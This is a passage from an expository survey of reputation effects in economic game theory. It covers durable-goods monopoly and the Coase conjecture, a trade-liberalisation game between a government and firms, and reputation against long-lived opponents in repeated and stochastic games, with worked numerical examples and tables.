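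Celentani and Pesendorfer construct an equilibrium in which the normal seller immediately charges 11/6, everyone buys, and the seller earns 11/6, or about 1.83. The seller can't get 2, the next price up, because buyers would conclude that it was normal and expect 11/6 in the next period. A high-value buyer would then wait, since buying at 2 would gain 3 and waiting would be worth 0.99 × 19/6, or about 3.14.

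Suppose the seller opens at 29/6 instead, to look tough. Buyers infer that it isn't the normal type. The two commitment types were equally likely, so each now has a probability of 1/2. A high-value buyer compares two options:

- buying now gives her 5 − 29/6, or about 0.17;
- waiting for a possible cut in period 101 gives her at least ½ × 0.99^100 × (5 − 11/6), or about ½ × 0.366 × 3.17 = 0.58.

The buyer waits. A hundred periods of high prices don't change her mind, because the two commitment types behave identically during those periods, like the two suppliers before installation. Waiting becomes more attractive as the possible price cut gets closer.

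In period 101 the late cutter would lower its price. A seller that still charges 29/6 has finally convinced buyers that it is the tough type, and the high-value buyers pay. A normal seller can then drop to 11/6 and sell to everyone else in period 102. Seen from the start, this is worth

½ × 0.99^100 × 29/6 + ½ × 0.99^101 × 11/6 ≈ 0.88 + 0.33 ≈ 1.22.

A normal seller who imitates toughness earns well below the 1.83 it gets by selling at once, so it has no reason to do so. Buyers were therefore right to think that a seller who opens at 29/6 isn't normal. Committing to the high price would have earned the seller 29/12, or about 2.42, which approaches 5/2 as the price steps get finer.

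A high-value buyer who sees the opening price of 29/6 will wait if she thinks there is at least about a 14% chance that the seller is the late cutter, so the example doesn't require an exact tie between the two commitment types.

### How long a record the buyer wants

If a price cut has even odds, a buyer does better to wait T periods for it than to buy now when ½ × δ^T × 19/6 > 1/6, that is, when δ^T > 2/19. The table gives the longest such wait and how much of its value a payoff keeps for the seller if the seller has to wait that long for it.

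| Buyer's discount factor | Longest wait, in periods | Value left to an equally patient seller | Value left to a seller with discount factor 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 12.5% | 99.97% |
| 0.9 | 21 | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.99 | 224 | 10.5% | 97.8% |
| 0.999 | 2,250 | 10.5% | 80% |
| 0.9999 | 22,511 | 10.5% | 10.5% |

More patient buyers demand a longer record from the seller before making a purchase they can't undo. A seller much more patient than its buyers can tolerate the time it takes to build that record. If the seller is only as patient as its buyers, it can lose almost 90% of the value, however patient they all are.

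The counterexample has a weakness in that it changes the set of types as the players become more patient, whereas Theorem 2 keeps that set fixed. Celentani and Pesendorfer choose a later price cut for each higher discount factor. If the late cutter always cut its price after 100 periods, a seller with a discount factor of 0.999 could earn about 3.0 by imitating toughness, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The adjustment is reasonable if players are patient because periods are short. A seller that cuts its price after a year waits 100 periods if each lasts about four days and 1,000 if each lasts about nine hours, but buyers discount the year by the same amount either way.

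Kim (2009), in *The Coase conjecture with incomplete information on the monopolist’s commitment*, extended a model by Inderst and reached a similar conclusion without a late cutter. In Kim's model the seller can change its price at any moment, and in the simplest version the only commitment type always charges the same price p. A normal seller imitates this type for a while and high-value buyers hold out for a while, each side hoping the other will give in.

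The rates at which the two sides give in follow from what each loses by holding out. Let r be the interest rate. A normal seller could earn 2 by cutting its price now, so waiting loses it 2r in interest per unit of time, and it gains p − 2 if the buyers give in. It is willing to continue only if they give in at a rate of 2r / (p − 2). A high-value buyer could gain 5 − p by buying now, and she saves p − 2 if the seller gives in. So the seller must give in at a rate of r(5 − p) / (p − 2).

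At a price of 29/6, buyers give in twelve times as fast as the seller. By the time all the high-value buyers have given in, the chance that the seller is still charging 29/6 has fallen only to (1/2)^(1/12), or 94%. A normal seller has no reason to continue beyond this point, since nobody is left who would pay 29/6. Only the tough type can remain, so buyers must have given that type a probability of 94% when the contest began. If their initial belief is lower, a normal seller sometimes cuts its price at the start, just often enough that a high opening price raises their belief to 94%. It earns 2 whether it cuts immediately or imitates the tough type.

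For these buyers, Kim's threshold at price p is (1/2)^((5 − p)/2). It is 71% at a price of 4, 50% at a price of 3, and above 35% at any price above 2. A 1% chance of the right commitment type adds nothing to the seller's payoff here, although it was enough for a patient firm in the repeated game.

Kim also considers a seller that chooses its price freely at the start and truly can't change it later. This seller also charges the lowest valuation unless buyers think such a seller is likely enough. If it charged more, it would bear the full loss from the buyers' waiting, because it couldn't end the contest by cutting its price.

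### Buying back and renting

Celentani and Pesendorfer find that when buyers hesitate because they can't undo a purchase, it isn't enough for the seller to offer to buy the good back. The purchase becomes reversible only if the seller commits to a repurchase price when it makes the sale. Without that commitment, a buyer who paid 29/6 and then sees the price fall to 11/6 can't return the good for what she paid, because the seller won't pay 29/6 for something it can now sell for only 11/6.

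A commitment to buy the good back at the sale price turns the sale into a rental. If the seller charges 29/6 and must buy the good back at the same price one period later, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.99 effectively pays 1% of the price, about 0.048. One period's use is worth 1% of 5, or 0.05, to a high-value buyer, so she accepts without predicting next period's prices. However, the seller now needs a binding promise to repurchase, which reputation was supposed to make unnecessary.

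Renting out the good from the start avoids this. Bulow showed in 1982 that a monopolist that rents can earn the full one-off monopoly payoff. At a rent of 0.05 per period, only the high-value half of the population rents, so the monopolist collects an average of 0.025 per person. At a rent of 0.02, everyone rents, but it collects only 0.02 per person. It has no reason to cut the rent, today or later, because the cut would also reduce its income from high-value customers. A monopolist that sells the good can lower its price after those customers have bought without losing any income from them. An income of 0.025 in every period is worth 0.025 / 0.01, or 2.5, in total.

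If the seller rents out the good, it needs no reputation, but buyers are worse off. When the seller sells at about 2, everyone gets the good and each high-value buyer gains about 3. Under renting, low-value buyers go without, and high-value buyers pay their full value for it.

A seller can also limit how fast it can sell. Gul and colleagues cite Kahn, who found that the monopolist keeps a positive profit if producing quickly is expensive. Kim cites McAfee and Wiseman, who studied a seller that must pay for capacity that buyers can see. This seller earns at least 29.8% of the one-off monopoly profit, however cheap the capacity is. In both cases, buyers have less reason to expect a sudden price cut because the seller couldn't profitably serve everyone at once.

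### High prices without commitment types

In *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) prove that as the time between offers shrinks to zero, every seller payoff from zero up to the one-off monopoly profit can occur in some subgame-perfect equilibrium. This result seems to contradict Coase. The seller has no hidden type, and its "reputation" is only the buyers' expectation that it will keep to its pricing plan.

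In *Sustainable Pricing in a Durable Goods Monopoly*, the threat behind the result is that everyone switches permanently to the low-price equilibrium if the seller ever departs from the plan. Gul and colleagues calculate that equilibrium for a market with no production cost and valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of δ, the opening price is √(1 − δ) / (1 + √(1 − δ)), and the seller's profit is half of this. At δ = 0.9999, the opening price is about 0.01 and the profit about 0.005. The one-off monopoly price would be 1/2, with a profit of 1/4, so the seller has a lot to lose by departing from a profitable plan.

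Holding the price at 1/2 wouldn't work, though. Once everyone with a higher valuation had bought, the seller would make no more sales at that price and would have no reason not to cut it. So the plan must lower the price slowly, to keep some future sales worth waiting for. These sales can be small, because once only buyers with valuations below 1/2 remain, switching to the low-price equilibrium would earn the seller only about 0.001.

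In this market, unlike the earlier example, buyers' valuations extend all the way down to the cost of production. In the example, every buyer values the good at 2 or more. Once the high-value buyers have bought, the seller can collect nearly 2 from everyone who remains, and no later plan could earn more. It will therefore cut the price regardless of what buyers would then believe about it. The high-value buyers foresee this, so the high-price plan fails there by backward induction, as the chain store's did.

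Ausubel and Deneckere's result is also closer to a folk theorem than to a reputation theorem, because it allows high prices without guaranteeing them. The low-price equilibrium still exists in their market, and the high-price equilibria rely on it as punishment. Gul and colleagues consider such markets the relevant case, because a seller will eventually serve everyone willing to pay more than the good costs.

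## Opening an economy to trade: when proving the point does the damage

In Celentani and Pesendorfer's third example, a government wants to convince its firms that it will expose them to foreign competition. If it proves this by opening the economy, the firms may go out of business before they are convinced. A shop that holds out for a high price loses time, but its buyers are still there when they come to believe that it won't lower the price. Reputation fails for the government even when it is far more patient than the firms, although that much patience was enough for the shop.

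A government may temporarily keep imports out to give domestic firms time to modernise, and warn them that the protection will end. But the firms may suspect that if they are still behind when it is due to end, the government will extend it rather than let them close. *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game* (Matsuyama, 1990) studies the threat to end protection in a game between one government and one firm, with no hidden types. In one equilibrium the threat works, and the government achieves the best possible temporary protection. However, this equilibrium is not *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that at some point both sides would prefer to drop the plan and agree on another.

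### Three states and one threat

Celentani and Pesendorfer adapt the game to a continuum of firms and an informed player, the government, whose type is hidden. Each firm is behind its foreign competitors, competitive with them, or out of business, and all firms start behind. In every period the government either protects the firms or opens the economy, while each firm that is behind decides whether to invest. Investing costs 1 and makes the firm competitive from the next period on. If the government opens the economy, every firm that is still behind goes out of business for good.

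| Firm's state | Profit under protection | Profit in an open economy | Next state if the economy is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 1 | 0 | Out of business |
| Competitive | 1 | 1 | Competitive |
| Out of business | 0 | 0 | Out of business |

(The printed formula gives the two profits of a firm that is behind the other way round. Patient firms would then invest without any threat, and the equilibrium that the paper goes on to describe would not exist.)

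The government's payoff is 0 in a period of protection. In an open economy, its payoff equals the share of firms that are competitive, so the government gains nothing, then or later, from opening an unprepared industry.

Without hidden types, there is an equilibrium in which firms never invest and the government never opens the economy. Firms don't invest because they expect no competition, and the government doesn't open because no firm would survive. If firms care enough about the future, there is also a good equilibrium in which they all invest in period 4 because they expect the economy to open in period 5. It opens, the firms survive, and the government earns 1 in every period from then on.

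Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero Luchtenberg (2007), in *To Open or Not to Open*, find a similar split in a richer model with two domestic firms. When foreign technology is far ahead but the government and at least one firm are patient, the outcome depends on expectations. Either the economy stays closed until a patient firm has modernised, or it opens at once and both firms go bankrupt.

In the repeated game, a small probability of the right commitment type was enough to rule out the bad equilibrium. One might hope for the same here.

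### Ten firms and a single demonstration

Suppose firms believe there is a 1% chance that the government is a commitment type that protects them for four periods, opens the economy in period 5 and keeps it open. They expect a normal government never to open an industry that can't compete. Ten firms represent the continuum, so each ignores the effect of its own choice on policy. Each has a discount factor of 0.9.

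Period 4 is a firm's last chance to invest in time for an opening in period 5. Staying in business from period 5 on is worth 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, and investing costs 1, so the firm invests if it thinks the probability of that opening is above 1/9 (about 11%). At 1%, investing saves it only 0.09 on average, so no firm invests.

| Period | A government that imitates the commitment type | Belief in the commitment type at the start | Firms in business at the start | Government's payoff |
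|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | protects | 1% | 10, all behind | 0 |
| 5 | opens | 1% | 10, all behind | 0 |
| 6 onwards | stays open | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The firms learn nothing during the four periods of protection, because both types protect. When the economy opens, their belief that the government is the commitment type jumps from 1% to 100%, since a normal government would not have opened it. But all ten firms go out of business in the same period. A normal government gets 0 whether it imitates the commitment type or protects forever, so it gains nothing from imitation, and the firms were right that it would not open the economy.

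The problem arises even though firms learn quickly. Whenever the economy opens after firms gave this a probability of at most 1/9, their belief in the commitment type rises at least ninefold. A belief that starts at 1% can rise that much only twice, so there can be at most two such surprises. A patient firm in the repeated game could easily have withstood two bad periods, but this government can't withstand even one. Choosing a later date doesn't help. If the commitment type opened in period 50, firms would face the same decision in period 49, with their belief still at 1%.

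### The worst state the plan can reach

Because of this failure, the guaranteed payoff in the theorem for a patient government is computed from the worst aggregate state that could arise under the government's plan.

For a plan ρ, let Λ(ρ) be the set of aggregate states that can arise if the government follows ρ, restarting it at the beginning of every block, and the firms do anything at all. Let W(ρ, λ) be the lowest average payoff that the government can get from ρ over a long block that starts in state λ, if firms respond almost optimally. The guarantee is then

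sup over plans ρ of [ inf over states λ in Λ(ρ) of W(ρ, λ) ].

The government evaluates each plan from the worst starting state for that plan, then picks the plan that does best. It has to allow for any behaviour by the firms because they may respond badly to the plan while they still doubt it. When they come to believe the government, the next block starts from whatever state was left by the blocks in which they doubted it.

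| Plan | Average payoff from the initial state | A worst state that can arise | Average payoff from that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open | 0 | All firms behind | 0 |
| Open in period 5 and stay open | almost 1 | All firms out of business | 0 |
| Open only once all firms have invested | 0 or almost 1, depending on what firms expect of each other | All firms behind | 0 |

Celentani and Pesendorfer argue that a plan which gives firms a reason to invest must open the economy at some date, which could ruin every firm. The third plan in the table never opens an unprepared industry, but not investing is still a sensible response to it, because if no other firm invests, the economy stays closed and a firm that invests alone has wasted its money. In general, the guarantee is 0 for any plan. If the plan keeps protecting firms for as long as nobody invests, they may reasonably never invest, and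 if it opens the economy at some point anyway, it can ruin them all.

The shop's plan was also conditional, but it worked because a buyer gained a little at the high price even if nobody else bought.

The run with ten firms describes an equilibrium in which the government earns 0. The theorem alone doesn't prove this, because it guarantees only that the government earns at least 0.

### Being able to commit, and having to prove it

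If the government could bind itself publicly to opening in period 5, all ten firms would invest by period 4 and none would close. At a discount factor of 0.99, the government's average payoff would be 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. A government that has to convince firms through its conduct that it will open gets 0 at any discount factor.

In the repeated game, a patient firm could do what it wanted customers to expect. Here, the committed government threatens to open the economy even if firms are unprepared, which would ruin them. Firms prepare because they believe the threat, so none are ruined. A government without a binding commitment can show that it means the threat only by opening while firms are unprepared, which causes the ruin that commitment would have prevented.

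The initial belief therefore determines the outcome in this example. Firms that start with a belief of 12% invest in period 4 without having seen a demonstration, but if they start at 1%, the only demonstration comes too late. Kim's seller also needed a fairly high initial belief.

More patient firms will invest at a lower probability that the economy will open, since they have more to lose by closing. If investing costs only one period's profit, a firm with a discount factor of 0.99 invests once it thinks that probability is above about 1%. But if firms are more patient because periods are shorter, the same investment costs many periods' profit, and the required probability doesn't change.

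The buyers of the durable good, by contrast, became harder to convince as they grew more patient, because they were the ones taking the irreversible action and could delay it. In the trade game, a firm's own irreversible action doesn't harm its future, because being competitive never hurts it. The firms also can't keep the economy closed. The government takes the irreversible action that causes the harm, and making the government more patient doesn't bring the firms back.

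### What would have to change

Celentani and Pesendorfer do not propose a remedy. The calculations below, which are not from the literature, extend their game by changing one feature at a time.

Suppose first that new firms can replace the old ones. Ten periods after an industry closes, ten new firms start up behind their competitors, knowing what happened to their predecessors. The government protects them for four periods and then opens the economy again. There can be at most two surprises, so it ruins at most two generations of firms. The third generation has invested by the time the economy opens in period 35, so the government is guaranteed an average payoff of at least β³⁴, where β is its discount factor. This bound is 0.71 when β is 0.99 and 0.97 when β is 0.999. Patience once again helps the government because the damage is now temporary.

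A government could also demonstrate its resolve on a few firms. The chain store could do this because fighting in one town left the entrants in later towns unharmed and better informed. Suppose each of the ten firms has a sector to itself, and the 1% commitment type opens one sector every five periods until all are open. At most two firms can be caught unprepared, so at least eight survive, and a very patient government can count on a payoff of nearly 0.8.

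This depends on having more sectors than surprises. If investing cost 8.1 instead of 1, a firm would have to be 90% sure before it invested. There could then be up to 43 surprises, and the government could lose all ten firms without convincing anyone. The count also doesn't measure the size of the sectors lost. If firms suspect that the government will open small sectors and always shield the biggest one, the surprise may come when it opens the biggest.

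*Starting Small in Free Trade Agreements* (Onder, 2009) studies a related problem and finds a case for starting with a few goods. One country doesn't know how likely its partner is to suffer a political shock, so it begins with a narrow agreement and widens it as its belief about the partner improves. In that problem, however, the uninformed country designs the agreement.

Partial liberalisation could work in a similar way. A small tariff cut might reduce the profits of unprepared firms without closing them, so the government could surprise them and still leave them time to react. But the cut is evidence of full opening only if governments that would stop halfway are less likely to make it. If they are just as likely to make it, firms learn nothing about whether the government will take the last step, which would close the unprepared ones.

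The government might also make its threat less drastic by opening the economy only with some probability. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, in *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, study regulators who want firms to develop cleaner technology. They find that in some settings the best policy is to regulate with some probability rather than with certainty, and that such a threat is credible and survives renegotiation. In the trade game, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would invest immediately if it believed that the economy had about a 1.3% chance of opening in each period. But the firm would still have to believe this, and a run of protected periods would do little to convince it.

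An outside party can supply the commitment instead. In *Impatience, International Competitiveness, and Political Constraints*, Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg (2004) interpret earlier work on temporary protection as suggesting that a government needs an international treaty, or a body such as the GATT, to make its threat credible. In the model in *Conditional versus Unconditional Trade Concessions for Developing Countries* (Conconi and Perroni, 2011), however, the government of a small economy can sustain free trade through reputation, without a large partner's help, if it is patient enough.

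Even a credible threat to open the economy may not make firms modernise. Mexico's tariff on cotton cloth fell from 45% in 1986 to 15% in 1988 and to zero by 1999. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero Luchtenberg consider the cuts after 1988 completely predictable, especially once Mexico had signed the North American trade agreement, yet few of the old textile firms survived. They point to an industry-wide labour contract that limited each weaver to six looms, when one weaver could have tended twenty automatic looms. The contract, which lasted until 1994, also fixed wages per piece, so better machines could not reduce labour costs. Short-sighted firms or a short-sighted government could also explain the collapse in their model, so the episode doesn't show which cause mattered most. But a firm that is certain the economy will open still won't invest if modernising costs more than survival is worth,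 which is nine periods' profit in the ten-firm example.

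## The general result for two long-lived players who both move the state

The households, buyers and firms in the last three cases were anonymous, so none of them had to consider how the informed player would react to its own choice. A manufacturer with one big supplier does have to consider this, because each side sees what the other does and can respond to it for years.

A single long-lived opponent is harder to convince than a series of short-lived ones, even though she sees the whole record and gains the most from reading it correctly. From the record she can learn how the informed player behaves after the actions she has taken, but not how he would respond to actions she has never tried. Those responses matter to her because she will still be playing when they come, whereas a customer who buys only once doesn't care how her purchase would affect the firm's treatment of later customers.

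### Sure of the action, afraid of the response

Mailath and Samuelson explain the problem by distinguishing between expecting an action and expecting a type. They adapt an example from Schmidt (1992), *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*. The informed player chooses up or down, and the uninformed player chooses left, centre or right. The informed player's payoff comes first in each cell.

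| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If he could commit to up, she would choose left and both would get 10. Against a series of opponents who each play once, a small chance that he is a type who always plays up would guarantee a patient normal type nearly 10.

Now suppose there is one patient opponent. She thinks he is normal with probability 80%, a type that always plays up with probability 10%, and an enforcer with probability 10%. The enforcer plays up as long as she alternates between left and right, but plays down forever if she ever breaks the pattern.

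In one equilibrium, she alternates between left and right forever. All three types play up in every period, so she is certain of up and never learns which type she faces. Playing right instead of left lowers her payoff by 1 and his by 17 in every second period, so she averages 9.5. If she switched to left throughout, she would get 10 from the normal and always-up types but at most 1 from the enforcer, for an expected payoff of at most 9.1. She therefore keeps alternating, and the normal type averages 1.5 however patient he is. Playing down wouldn't help him, because it would reveal him as normal and leave both of them with 1 from then on.

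A less likely enforcer does less harm. If his probability is 1%, he could still make her play right in one period out of twelve, because she loses 0.083 on average by doing so and would lose 0.09 by testing him. The normal type would then lose about 1.4 of his 10.

The normal type can take over the enforcer's role, so a separate enforcer isn't needed. Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* in which the informed player is either normal or, with probability 0.1%, a type that always plays up.

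| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −2 | 1, −1 |

His commitment payoff is 2. But if both discount factors are at least 0.99 and he is at least as patient as she is, there is an equilibrium in which he gets only 1. He always plays up, and a public coin toss determines whether she should play left or right. If she plays left when she should play right, she gains 2 immediately, but the punishment that follows is worth at most 0.81 to her, less than the 1 she gives up. At a discount factor of 0.99, the punishment requires her to play right for up to 91 periods. In each of these periods, until he first plays down, she expects him to do so with probability 6%. If she played left when he played down, she would lose 2 and face something even worse afterward. Since she always follows the coin toss in equilibrium, she never sees the punishment, and she can't learn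 from his good record that he wouldn't carry it out.

### When nothing worse can happen

Her fear of later punishment matters only if she has something to lose. Schmidt (*Econometrica*, 1993) found a class of games in which she doesn't. A game has *conflicting interests* if the action to which the informed player would most like to commit holds the uninformed player to her minmax payoff. If she thinks it likely enough that he will always play this action, she loses nothing by playing a best response to it, because no later punishment could leave her with less than her minmax payoff.

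The chain store is such a game. In Mailath and Samuelson's version, the store earns 5 and its rival gets 0 if she stays out. If she enters, both get 2 when the store gives in and −1 when it fights. The most she can get against a store that always fights is therefore 0.

Suppose the store faces one long-lived rival instead of a new one in each town. She may enter even when she expects a fight, hoping that the store will give in later. But with a discount factor of 0.9, one lost fight lowers her average payoff by 0.1, and concessions that start 36 or more periods later can make up less than half of that loss. So she enters only if she sees at least a 2.4% chance that the store will stop fighting within 36 periods. If the store fights throughout those periods, her belief that it is the type that always fights rises by a factor of at least 1/0.976.

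Starting from 1%, this can happen at most 186 times. So she enters fewer than 6,700 times, and a store with a discount factor of 0.99999 can count on an average of about 4.6. But if the rival's discount factor is 0.99, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.1 million entries, which makes the guarantee worthless to the same store. The true number of entries may be far smaller than these limits, but the limits show why the theorem requires one side to be much more patient than the other. For any fixed discount factor of the uninformed player, the informed player gets at least close to his commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium once his discount factor is high enough.

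Schmidt also considers games in which each player is unsure of the other's type. If such a game is symmetric and has conflicting interests, the players can't both get their favourite outcome. The advantage goes to the player who is sufficiently more patient, or who seems sufficiently more likely to be committed.

The result covers reputations for toughness much better than reputations for trustworthiness. In the game between the firm and its customers, high effort gives the customer 3, while her minmax payoff is 1. A long-lived customer would have a lot to lose from a punishment, so the theorem doesn't apply. In the prisoner's dilemma it applies but adds nothing, because the informed player's best fixed action is to defect, which guarantees him only what he can get anyway. Schmidt shows that conflicting interests are also necessary for the result to hold regardless of which other types the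 uninformed player considers possible.

Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996) worked out what reputation still guarantees the informed player without conflicting interests. In Mailath and Samuelson's account, an uninformed player who keeps seeing the same action can't go on choosing responses that give her less than her minmax payoff. But she may choose any other response, so the informed player is guaranteed only his payoff from the one of these he likes least.

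This guarantee is still useful in some games. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets 3 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other's and 0 if they don't meet. The uninformed player can secure 3/4. If the informed player always goes to his favourite place, she must join him at least three quarters of the time to get that much, so he is guaranteed at least 9/4. But if the firm faces one long-lived customer, high effort guarantees it only 0, less than the 1 it could get by shirking. When the firm works hard, even the cheap product gives the customer 2, well above her minmax payoff of 1, so she may keep buying it.

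More complicated commitment types don't help the informed player if their strategies have only finite complexity. As Celentani and colleagues describe the result, in some Nash equilibrium he still gets only about what he could get from a fixed action if his opponent chose the acceptable response he likes least.

### Learning from accidents

Celentani and colleagues found one way around the problem. They assume that the informed player sees only a noisy signal of his opponent's action, and that every signal can occur whatever she does. If he rewards some signals and punishes others, she will occasionally receive each reward and punishment by accident, and so learn how he responds to offences without deliberately committing one.

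Under this assumption, and with suitable commitment types, a very patient informed player gets nearly what he could earn by publicly committing to a plan of rewards and punishments. If the uninformed player is also patient, but less patient than he is, he gets nearly the highest payoff that leaves her with her minmax payoff.

The informed player's guarantee can exceed his payoff from mutual cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each intended action goes wrong with probability ε. His guarantee is then close to 3/2 − 2ε, or 1.4 when ε is 5%. He can get this by cooperating only every other period while his opponent always cooperates, which gives him nearly all the gains from the relationship. She accepts this because the punishment for refusing would leave her no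 better off.

The theorem holds for any amount of noise above zero, but the informed player has to be more patient when there is less noise. His opponent waits about 4,300 periods on average to see 43 responses if an accidental offence happens once in 100 periods, and about 43,000 if it happens once in 1,000. Celentani and colleagues therefore consider the result most relevant when the noise is significant.

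The signals must also let her tell his actions apart whatever she does herself. Celentani and colleagues point out that otherwise she might choose an action that keeps her from learning what he is doing, as the buyer did by keeping her old system, and his reputation would never develop.

They also suggest why one player might be so much more patient than the other. The informed player may face many identical opponents in turn rather than one, and they all observe the whole history. Each opponent plays in only some of the periods, so each cares less about the future of the game than the informed player does.

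### Punishing for longer each time

Without such accidents, the informed player has to make his opponent want to try the move she fears. Evans and Thomas (1997) showed how a commitment type can do this in *Reputation and Experimentation in Repeated Games with Two Long-Run Players*.

In Mailath and Samuelson's description, the type has a favourite action and a response he wants his opponent to give to it. His behaviour is divided into phases numbered from 0. Phase k begins with k periods in which he holds her to her minmax payoff, whatever she does. He then plays his favourite action for as long as she gives the response he wants. If she does anything else, phase k + 1 begins. Her first offence therefore brings one period of punishment and her tenth brings ten, with no upper limit on the length.

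In the first example, this type's favourite action is up, the response he wants is left, and he punishes by playing down. Suppose that his opponent is patient and still alternates between left and right. She has learned that right brings a punishment, but she fears that always playing left may make him play down forever. For simplicity, suppose also that she expects every further punishment to last k periods. Each cycle then gives her 10 for left, 9 for right and 1 in each of the k punishment periods, for an average of (19 + k) / (2 + k) per period. Always playing left gives her an average of 10 if her fear is unfounded and 1 if it is justified.

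| Length of each punishment, k | Her average if she keeps alternating | Chance of a good outcome above which she tries left throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 6.7 | 63% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 38% |
| 8 | 2.7 | 19% |
| 98 | 1.2 | 2% |

With longer punishments, a smaller chance of a good outcome is enough for her to take the risk, because continuing to play as she does becomes almost as bad for her as the outcome she fears. When she plays left, an informed player imitating the commitment type responds with up. If she had doubted this, the response surprises her and raises her belief in the type. As before, such surprises can happen only finitely many times.

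The table also suggests why the punishments must keep growing. If they stopped at 8 periods, an opponent who saw only a 10% chance of a good outcome would never try left. Mailath and Samuelson note that no machine with finitely many states could carry out the full strategy, because it would have to count offences without limit. So it isn't enough to assume that the opponent gives some probability to every strategy of finite complexity, and a real opponent may not have this type in mind at all. Mailath and Samuelson want a better theory of which commitment types are likely.

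Evans and Thomas show that, with this type, if the uninformed player is patient enough, a much more patient informed player is guaranteed nearly his highest payoff among outcomes that give her at least her minmax payoff. If she is less patient, he gets at least nearly his commitment payoff, which extends Schmidt's result beyond games of conflicting interests. He must still be much more patient than she is.

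Earlier work showed that reputation may fail when both players are equally patient. *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2009) obtains a positive result for that case, again by assuming that the informed player observes his opponent imperfectly.

### What a state lets the opponent protect

In all these games, the opponent's minmax payoff is the same in every period, so every punishment has the same baseline. When the state changes, the minmax payoff can change with it. Marlats (2011), in *Effets de réputation dans un problème de hold-up*, studied a single example in which one side must invest before the other can exploit the investment. In 2021 Marlats extended Evans and Thomas's result to stochastic games with finitely many states.

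Let q(s′ | a, b, s) be the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s, the informed player chooses a and the uninformed player chooses b. The informed player has a target plan that specifies what both players should do in each state. Under this plan, a *recurrent set* is a group of states that play never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state. If the plan for the buyer and her supplier is that she installs the new system and he works hard, the new system is a recurrent set by itself. The old system isn't part of one, because play eventually leaves it for good.

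An action b of the uninformed player blocks a transition from s to s′ if

q(s′ | a, b, s) = 0 for every action a of the informed player.

The buyer blocks the installation by waiting, because no action by the supplier can then cause it. An action that only makes the transition less likely doesn't count as blocking.

The buyer's minmax payoff now depends on the state as well. She can secure 1 per period by waiting under the old system, but a supplier who always shirks leaves her with 0 under the new one. By blocking, she stays in the state where he can hurt her less.

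Two changes to the example show how this protection can disappear. First, suppose the buyer can try to go back to the old system, and each attempt succeeds with probability 20%. Even against the worst supplier, she then spends only five periods on average with the new system before she is back at 1. Second, suppose she can't go back, but the old system breaks down with probability 20% per period and the new one replaces it automatically. She can then only delay the change. Each cell below gives what she can secure if she starts with the old system and if she starts with the new one.

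| Buyer's discount factor | Original game: old, new | She can go back: old, new | The old system breaks down: old, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.64 | 0.36, 0 |
| 0.99 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.95 | 0.05, 0 |
| 0.999 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.995 | 0.005, 0 |

In the original game, the gap between the two states remains however patient the buyer is. With either change, the gap shrinks towards zero as she becomes more patient, so a patient buyer gains almost nothing by holding on to the old system. This is because the new system is less dangerous when she can go back, and the old system offers her no lasting safety when it breaks down.

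In the 2021 article, reputation effects can be expected if nothing is irreversible, or if the uninformed player has only weak control of the transitions. They are unlikely if she has strong control and some changes are irreversible, as in the hold-up problem. The first condition resembles the reversibility condition for crowds, except that there each household had to be able to correct its own position, while here the informed player is trying to reach a position that his opponent may prefer to avoid.

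A game can also satisfy both conditions at once. It is *irreducible despite player 2's actions*, where player 2 is the uninformed player, if for every pair of states s and s′ there is a chain of states s₁ = s, s₂, …, s_T = s′ such that, at each step t before the last, the informed player has an action a with

q(s_{t+1} | a, b, s_t) > 0 for every action b of the uninformed player.

In words, the condition is that he has some chance of getting from any state to any other, whatever she does. Neither change to the buyer's game is enough to meet it. If she can go back to the old system, she can also refuse to install the new one again. If the old system can break down, the new one is still absorbing. But the condition would hold if each system broke down with probability 20% per period and was then replaced by the other.

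### A type that punishes blocking

The commitment type in the proof again moves through numbered phases, but it has to do more than Evans and Thomas's type. In normal phase n, it follows its part of the target plan with probability 1 − α, where α is small, and otherwise picks one of its other actions at random. It randomizes in this way in every normal period, not just after an offence.

These random departures keep the state moving. Suppose the uninformed player chooses an action under which the next state on the path can be reached only if the informed player departs from its plan. The transition is still possible, but a type that followed its plan rigidly would never make it happen, whereas random departures eventually will.

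If she plays a blocking action in normal phase n, the type punishes her by holding her to her minmax payoff for n periods, then begins normal phase n + 1. If she departs from the plan without blocking while play is still on its way to a recurrent set, the type ignores the departure.

If she departs from the plan without blocking inside a recurrent set, the type doesn't always punish her immediately, because she may be in a state where her minmax payoff is high and punishment would hardly hurt. It first keeps playing as in a normal phase and waits for a state where she is most vulnerable within that set. If play reaches such a state, or if she blocks a transition in the meantime, it holds her to her minmax payoff for the rest of the n periods, and then normal phase n + 1 begins. If a time limit runs out first, it goes straight to normal phase n + 1 without holding her to her minmax payoff.

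### How the proof works

As in the repeated game, the informed player can imitate this type, so in equilibrium he must earn at least what imitation would give him. The proof bounds how much his opponent can lower his payoff while he imitates it.

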